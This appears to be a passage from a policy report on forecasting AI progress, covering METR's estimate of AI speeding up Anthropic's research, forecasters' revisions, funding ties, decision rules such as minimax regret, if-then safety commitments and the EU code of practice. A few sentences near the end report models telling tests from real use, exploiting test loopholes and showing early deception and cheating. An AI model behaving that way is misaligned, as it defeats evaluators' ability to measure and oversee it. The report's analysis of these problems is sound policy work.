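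Code counts are also an unreliable measure. Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as much code per person in mid-2026 as they did from 2021 to 2025, but the company's own *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the real gain.

Cotra, who now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that something like 12 times could nevertheless be right. Her argument works backwards from the doubled pace:

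1. Training computation has not sped up, so better algorithms must supply the whole acceleration. They must be arriving two to three times as fast.
2. Researchers need computation to test ideas, as well as time to have them. If the two matter equally, multiplying labour by four only doubles the rate of discovery. The labour of researchers must therefore have risen four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more, perhaps ten times.

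The agreement between ten and 12 is interesting, but it depends on uncertain assumptions. If algorithms are arriving 2.5 times as fast, step 2 requires about six times the labour, assuming that labour and computation matter equally. It would require only four times if labour mattered twice as much as computation, and about 16 times if it mattered half as much. Cotra calls her own figure very uncertain. The programmers in 2025 overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the staff at Anthropic made an error of the same size, they would still be working eight times as fast, but nobody has shown that the error stays the same size as the tools improve.

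### Who changed their minds

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. He said he had been seriously wrong, and that the report had greatly raised his estimate of the chance of superintelligence within one to two years. Shlegeris now thinks there is about a one in three chance that a company will build superintelligence within a year. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026).

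Paul Christiano, who used to lead AI safety work for the US government, gave a similar forecast in November. He estimated a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The forecast is notable because Christiano had long been associated with the view that AI would transform the world gradually.

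These revisions are largely responses to the same report, and many of the people involved discuss forecasts with one another, so the revisions are not separate pieces of evidence. Cotra, for example, thanks Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland in her article for their comments. If Ord's reading is correct, Greenblatt's original forecast was about right and he should not have changed it much.

Mowshowitz aimed his warning against overreacting at people who now expect superintelligence in 2027. Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, gives about a 20% chance that AI will improve itself past every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Naam argues that forecasters should be moving their dates later, because the gap between benchmark results and real work inside AI companies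 is growing.

The episode also gave the companies' claims some support. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times six weeks before METR published, while METR's own team had not expected to find a substantial one.

### Money and independence

In late 2024 Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark that several forecasting questions depend on. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI's contract had kept it from saying so earlier, and some of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known. Epoch AI said OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems and solutions. Epoch AI later withheld 50 solutions from OpenAI.

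OpenAI first announced a score of about 25% for its o3 model. The version it released scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it. The released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested, and OpenAI had probably let its own run for longer, so the gap doesn't prove cheating. By the end of 2025, a Google model had scored about 38%, close to OpenAI's best, without the early access that OpenAI had. That access therefore can't explain most of the later progress, but forecasters who started from 25% were relying on a company's own test.

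Forecasters have ties to AI companies as well. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on its safety and security committee, although he gives his forecasts as a private citizen. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI. Erdil co-founded Mechanize, a company that sells training material to AI developers. A member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic around the time of the assessment and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR takes no payment from AI companies but accepts free use of their models.

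It is often unclear which way any bias runs. Christiano's warnings could hurt OpenAI if governments act on them, or help it by making its products sound powerful. Outside evaluators' need for access to companies creates a more predictable pressure. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computation between capabilities and safety.

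Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Complete independence is hard to achieve. Even for their own report, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the first draft. Complete independence would also have kept METR from the only data it could use to answer its question. It is more practical to ask who could have stopped a finding from being published. In METR's case, it kept control of its conclusions but gave up control of the evidence.

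### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can help cause what it predicts, as Moore's law did. In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year, and predicted ten more doublings, from about 64 components to about 65,000. In 1975 he revised the forecast to one doubling every two years. A chip factory needs machines, chemicals and design software from many suppliers, all ready at the same time, so from the 1990s the industry published shared roadmaps of what each future generation of chips would require and when. Suppliers invested to meet those dates because they expected everyone else to, and because they expected to lose customers if they fell behind.

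Moore's law therefore held for so long partly because the industry coordinated around it, and not only because it was a good forecast. But companies' belief in the law could not remove physical limits or costs, and the industry stopped updating its main roadmap in 2016, when shrinking the parts of a chip had become much harder and more expensive.

OpenAI's target date of March 2028 works in a similar way. The company will move people and chips to work on meeting it, and investors who find the date credible will help pay for them. Rivals may hurry too if they believe it. A correct forecast of this kind is weaker evidence of foresight than a correct forecast about something the forecaster can't influence.

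A forecast can also look wrong partly because people believed it. In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down because AI was increasingly building its successors, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division supported him. If companies do slow down because they believe forecasts of superhuman AI researchers in 2027, those researchers will arrive later than they otherwise would have.

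McCandlish's defence of the redactions depends on the same kind of influence. He argues that rivals could use the missing pages to develop AI faster. If he is right, publishing the evidence for METR's estimate would help outsiders check it but would also bring superhuman AI closer.

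## How governments and companies decide when forecasts disagree

Governments and companies must make decisions about advanced AI before anyone can check the forecasts. In November 2026, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself until it surpassed every human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. An official doesn't always need to know who is right, because the same action may make sense at either probability.

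### The threshold rule

Suppose a precaution costs 1 (in billions of euros, say) and would prevent a loss of 20. If the loss would otherwise happen with probability *p*, the precaution saves 20 × *p* on average, which is more than it costs whenever *p* is above 5%. In general, a precaution is worth taking when:

probability of the loss > cost of the precaution / size of the loss it prevents

Suppose a precaution costs 1 and would save 20 if the harm it guards against occurred. A forecaster who puts the probability of that harm at 10% expects the precaution to save 2, and one who puts it at 60% expects it to save 12. Both should recommend spending 1, so this decision doesn't depend on which of them is right.

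Some real disagreements are of this kind. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written for governments, describes a pilot study on whether AI might make six years' worth of progress in two. Specialists in AI forecasting gave this a median chance of 20% and superforecasters gave it 8%, both above 5%.

The rule assumes that the precaution would prevent the whole loss. If it would prevent only a quarter, the threshold rises from 5% to 20%, and a forecaster who puts the risk at 10% should now reject it. Bengio and colleagues report that there is little evidence of how well AI companies' safety practices work in the real world. Officials may therefore learn more from testing a precaution than from commissioning another forecast.

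The rule also gives poor guidance about extreme losses. If the loss is a million times the cost, the threshold is one in a million, and no forecaster can tell a risk just above that from one just below it. Sarma and colleagues warn that this reasoning, taken to extremes, can justify almost any spending on precautions.

### When the disagreement changes the decision

Now suppose the precaution costs 6, perhaps because it delays useful products. It is then worth taking only if the probability of harm is above 30%. At 10%, doing nothing costs 2 on average, which is less than the precaution. At 60%, doing nothing costs 12 on average, so the precaution is worth taking. Officials therefore have to choose between the two forecasts unless they find a cheaper precaution.

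Two organisations can also accept the same forecast and reach different decisions. Suppose a company would bear only a tenth of the loss of 20 and the public would bear the rest. A precaution that costs the company 1 is then worth it to the company only if the probability of the loss is above 50%. At a probability of 10%, the government wants the precaution and the company doesn't, although neither has made a mistake. Competition raises the company's costs further. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said it was at a competitive disadvantage after pausing training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September 2026.

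Disagreements about dates matter because preparations take time. If a programme to train government experts to test AI takes four years, someone who expects superhuman AI in 2027 would rather borrow experts from companies now, because the programme would finish too late. Someone who expects it in 2040 would prefer the programme. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time if the shortest credible forecasts are right. They advise starting at once and doing the quickest ones first.

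A median date is a poor guide to whether the programme can wait. Delaying it by a year leaves the country without the new experts in the fifth year from now. The delay is a mistake if the chance that superhuman AI arrives in that year, multiplied by the loss from not having the experts, exceeds the money saved by waiting. A forecaster whose median is 2045 might still give that year enough probability to justify starting now.

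### Minimax regret

Sometimes officials don't trust any of the probabilities. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a paper on climate economics, calls this deep uncertainty. Officials can still choose a policy without probabilities by comparing regrets. A policy's regret in a given future is how much worse it does than the best policy for that future. The table uses the precaution that costs 6 and prevents a loss of 20.

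| Policy | Cost if AI advances fast | Cost if AI advances slowly | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | 6 (regret 0) | 6 (regret 6) | 6 |
| Wait | 20 (regret 14) | 0 (regret 0) | 14 |

Minimax regret means choosing the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest, which here is to prepare now. A government that prepares unnecessarily could have saved 6 by waiting, but one that waits when it needed to prepare could have saved 14 by preparing.

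Minimax regret does not fully remove the need for a forecast. With two policies and two futures, it always gives the same answer as treating the futures as equally likely, so officials who use it are acting as if they had forecast a 50% chance of fast progress. The answer also depends on which futures they put in the table. If the loss in the fast future were 10 instead of 20, the largest regret from waiting would be 4, and officials using the rule would wait.

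The method is more useful when it leads people to look for better policies. Suppose a government can prepare in stages, spending 2 now and more if AI advances fast, for a total cost of 9 in the fast future. The regrets are then 3 if AI advances fast and 2 if it doesn't, so the staged plan beats both of the others. Neither forecaster would choose it, but each should find it nearly as good as their favourite:

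- At a 10% chance of fast progress, the staged plan costs 2.7 on average, against 2 for waiting.
- At a 60% chance, it costs 6.2 on average, against 6 for preparing now.

A more cautious rule is to choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. This rule favours preparing now, which never costs more than 6. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* describes the worst-case rule as often too conservative and minimax regret as less so.

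Robust decision-making, which RAND helped develop, applies the same idea on a larger scale. Analysts test a plan in hundreds or thousands of simulated futures, look for the conditions in which it fails badly, then change the plan and test it again. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) similarly uses minimax regret to compare climate policies across 100 model structures from published research. This would be hard to copy for AI because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, few people have built independent models of when AGI will arrive. Simulations based on two or three related models would share the same blind spots.

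### RAND's advice

Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to decide which scenarios to plan for. American defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is, because it is plausible, would matter enormously and takes a long time to prepare for. By the same reasoning, governments would plan for AI that takes over AI research within a few years, even if most officials doubt it will happen.

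They also advise matching each policy to the evidence it needs.

| Policy | When to act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | When tests show a dangerous ability, before release | A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists |
| Research, computing infrastructure and training | Continuously, whatever the forecasts | These take years to build and are costly to stop and restart |
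| Help for workers | When jobs, wages or productivity change | Governments can measure these changes and adjust their response |

This is a sensible way to avoid unnecessary arguments about dates, since an official who expects AGI in 2050 can still support testing today. As for the third row, governments can't create unemployment insurance or retraining schemes in a few months, so Sarma and colleagues want those systems built in advance and expanded when job losses appear.

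The second row is less convincing. Funding AI research can bring advanced AI closer, so supporting it "whatever the forecasts" is not neutral. If fast progress proved dangerous, that funding would leave less time for the security work in the first row. Sarma and colleagues argue that pausing funding would let competitors get ahead. That may be true, but the claim needs evidence as much as a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive does.

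#### Triggers for thinking again

Sarma and colleagues suggest choosing in advance which events would make planners revise their assumptions, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or substantially automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic's figure for August 2026 is about a quarter, which would put that company halfway to the second event, though officials would have to rely on the company's own report.

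Sarma and colleagues advise against tripwires that set off a policy automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that their designers expected to last for years, and governments did not change course dramatically afterward. People find it hard to specify the right threshold in advance and then disagree about what it means when AI reaches it. A trigger that only starts a review avoids some of these problems, but a government can easily hold the review and then do nothing.

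They also want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how much a given policy would delay a dangerous ability or reduce the harm from it. Applying the threshold rule requires these answers, because the rule depends on how much of the loss a precaution prevents. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, similarly argues that the chance of disaster from building AI depends on what developers and governments do, and so isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He runs one of the companies taking the risk, so he has an interest in that view, but it is hard to dispute.

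### Commitments triggered by measured ability

Many AI companies have promised safeguards that depend on what their models can do, so nobody has to agree on when those abilities will arrive. Anthropic calls these if-then commitments. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, for example, then the company must protect it better against theft and misuse. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

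These commitments work only if the company notices that a model has crossed a threshold. If the length of tasks that AI can do doubles every four months, it grows 2.8-fold in the six months between two rounds of tests. A model that is safely below the threshold in one round could have a successor well above it by the next.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, included a safety buffer, meaning that tests were supposed to give a warning while models were still some way short of a threshold. In an October 2024 entry in its policy history (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, because it couldn't confidently predict how far away the threshold was with the methods it had. It relied on rough predictions instead. In the same update, it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. Setting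 a safety buffer requires a forecast, so if-then commitments reduce the need for forecasting but don't remove it.

Measurement became harder as the models improved. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. It had already promised to publish a report on the risk of sabotage for each significantly more capable model, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. This is better than waiting for proof, because the company must publish the report even when it is unsure whether a model has crossed the threshold.

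The wording of a threshold can matter as much as the measurement. Until April 2026, Anthropic's research threshold could mean either that AI had doubled the pace of overall AI progress or that it had doubled researchers' productivity. Anthropic then clarified that it meant the pace of progress. Its staff reported a fourfold productivity gain that month, and if the true gain was even half that, models had already reached the threshold under the productivity reading.

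Anthropic didn't say it had met the threshold until November, which was several months late if METR's suspicion about the July models was right. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company had admitted, in an earlier filing for its share sale, that it hadn't always noticed accelerations immediately and might miss future ones. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic had activated part of its policy by 19 November.

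Tests can also miss an ability a model already has. Bengio and colleagues say it has become more common for models to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. And companies can change their own rules. Anthropic issued eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, and the latest revised its threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Some revisions fixed real problems, but outsiders get limited assurance from a commitment that a company can rewrite as it approaches the threshold.

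#### The steps of November 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will also wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable. Business Standard reports that Amodei called the delay proactive and said no security incident had prompted it. Anthropic is therefore acting partly on a forecast that AI will speed up its own development.

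The 14 days give Anthropic time to measure what a new model can do before the model helps build its successor. That is long enough for standard tests but probably too short to reveal a change in the pace of research, which METR needed eleven weeks to estimate.

On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed a broader rule that would limit how far superintelligent systems can exceed human abilities and require safeguards before systems cross each successive threshold. Enforcing it would require people to measure abilities beyond their own. METR's measurements were already unreliable in May for tasks that take a person more than 16 hours, which are well within human ability.

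### How official bodies handle the uncertainty

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act too early, they may introduce measures that don't work and are hard to remove, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people unprotected. More than 100 experts contributed to the review, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The review recommends no specific policies, but says that the uncertainty makes it essential to plan for several scenarios.

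The scenarios it uses come from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably | Passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster after about 1960 |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant for structured work | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that can do many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Moore's law |
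| Progress accelerates | Matches or beats people at cognitive work | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

Bengio and colleagues call all four futures plausible but don't say how likely each one is. This avoids false precision and may have helped so many contributors to agree. But a minister can't apply the threshold rule without those likelihoods, and may plan for whichever future is most comfortable.

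The first scenario is already out of date. It assumes that AI's abilities stay largely unchanged after 2025, but in 2026 AI systems solved mathematical problems that had been open for generations. Progress could still stall before 2030, but at a much higher level. Official scenarios about AI probably need updating at least once a year.

#### Europe's code of practice

European regulators ask companies to make forecasts themselves. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out a voluntary way for companies to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to providers of the most advanced models, and companies that sign it agree to:

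- define levels of risk by measurable abilities, including at least one level that their models haven't reached
- estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level reached so far, and explain their assumptions and uncertainties
- review their safety framework at least once a year, considering how they expect to develop and use models over the next 12 months
- leave a safety margin for errors in their tests and for improvements in a model after testing
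- take action before going further if a risk is unacceptable or will foreseeably become so soon

The estimates can be ranges or probabilities, and companies can draw on surveys and combined forecasts. This is a good use of forecasting because the time spans are short and the companies have the best information. The code also tells companies to consider how accurate similar assessments have been when they set the safety margin. Companies must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework, so the office could compare their estimates with what happened and learn whose estimates to trust.

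In a statement reprinted in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting said that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following the latest AI developments and considering what they meant for the office's work. They asked for a foresight unit and for 100 staff in the office's AI safety unit.

The AI Act itself contains a forecast that has become less reliable. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The experts drafted the chapter with 5 to 15 companies in mind, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. Better algorithms could also let capable models fall below it. If they cut the computation needed by a factor of three each year, a model as capable as one trained with 10^25 operations in 2024 would need only about 4 × 10^23 in 2027. Bengio and colleagues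 say the evidence can't rule out a factor as low as two or as high as six, which would put the 2027 figure anywhere from about 10^24 to 5 × 10^22. Regulators who rely on computation would miss such a model unless they lowered the threshold or tested its abilities directly.

#### Scenarios built from combinations

The British government used a technique called morphological analysis for its scenarios of AI in 2030. CFG, a Brussels think tank, used the same technique for its own AI scenarios for policymakers. It chose nine yes-or-no questions whose answers could change major decisions, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold and whether many countries sign a binding safety agreement. The answers can combine in 512 ways. CFG removed combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten types of future.

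The technique makes planners consider combinations they might otherwise overlook, such as rapid progress without a clear leader. But the resulting scenarios are not a representative sample of possible futures. CFG left out futures in which powerful, freely downloadable models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It said it did so because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because such futures were unlikely. The number of scenarios that include misuse therefore doesn't show how likely misuse is.

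#### American testing before release

The American government relies on testing finished models. A June 2026 executive order asked companies to voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, officials finalised the testing framework by early August but had not published it by September, and companies don't have to say whether they took part.

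Testing a finished model is more reliable than predicting what it will do. But a test shortly before release comes late if the main danger is AI speeding up AI research, because a company can use a model in its own research long before selling it. Keeping the framework secret also prevents outsiders from knowing which abilities would worry officials, so they can't forecast when a model will have them.

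### Resilience or early limits

Narayanan and Kapoor consider probabilities of AI catastrophe too unreliable for policy. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they say they would rather strengthen society's ability to withstand harm than restrict AI because of a speculative forecast. A hospital that can quickly restore its computers after a cyberattack is better off whether AI advances fast or slowly, and whether or not the attacker used AI. Like the staged plan in the regret example, such measures are useful in many futures, so people who disagree about superintelligence can support them.

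Resilience also addresses a weakness of capability triggers. A model may show a dangerous ability on a test but be of little use to an attacker who lacks equipment, skill or time. Sarma and colleagues, citing Narayanan and Kapoor, agree that a new ability's effect on security depends on such barriers. A government that improves its defences can reduce the harm without first determining how dangerous each model is.

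Early limits have drawbacks too. Sarma and colleagues mention compliance costs that large companies can bear more easily than small ones, obstacles to using AI for defence, and research that nobody ever starts, which is easy to ignore because nobody can count it. A limit may also survive after the forecast behind it proves wrong, because companies and officials have organised their work around it.

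The case for acting before there is proof depends mostly on time. Bengio and colleagues note that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major laws usually take years. Suppose a law takes three years to pass and put into effect, and convincing evidence of a danger appears one year before the harm. If a government waits for that evidence, its law will take effect two years after the harm. Building resilience may not help enough, because it also takes years and some losses, such as human extinction, can't be repaired.

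Both sides can cite recent experience. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio said that a number of concerns "were only theoretical until this year", and the article lists early signs of deception and cheating in advanced models among the new findings. Waiting a year therefore produced better evidence, as those who favour patience would hope. But the evidence came from models that companies had already built, and even a law introduced immediately would take years to apply.

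The two approaches are less opposed than they sound. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Kapoor helped write and Narayanan advised on, treats resilience as necessary because other safeguards will sometimes fail. The approaches conflict mainly over burdensome limits that are hard to reverse, where the probability of harm does matter. A six-week training delay is a small enough burden that a fairly low probability of serious harm could justify it. A permanent ban on training larger models would need much stronger evidence, because it would give up their benefits for as long as it lasted.

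Governments can also prepare to impose limits without imposing them yet. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI research. Developing those tools would cost money even if nobody used them, but without them, a government that became convinced of the danger in 2028 might have no practical way to slow the research.
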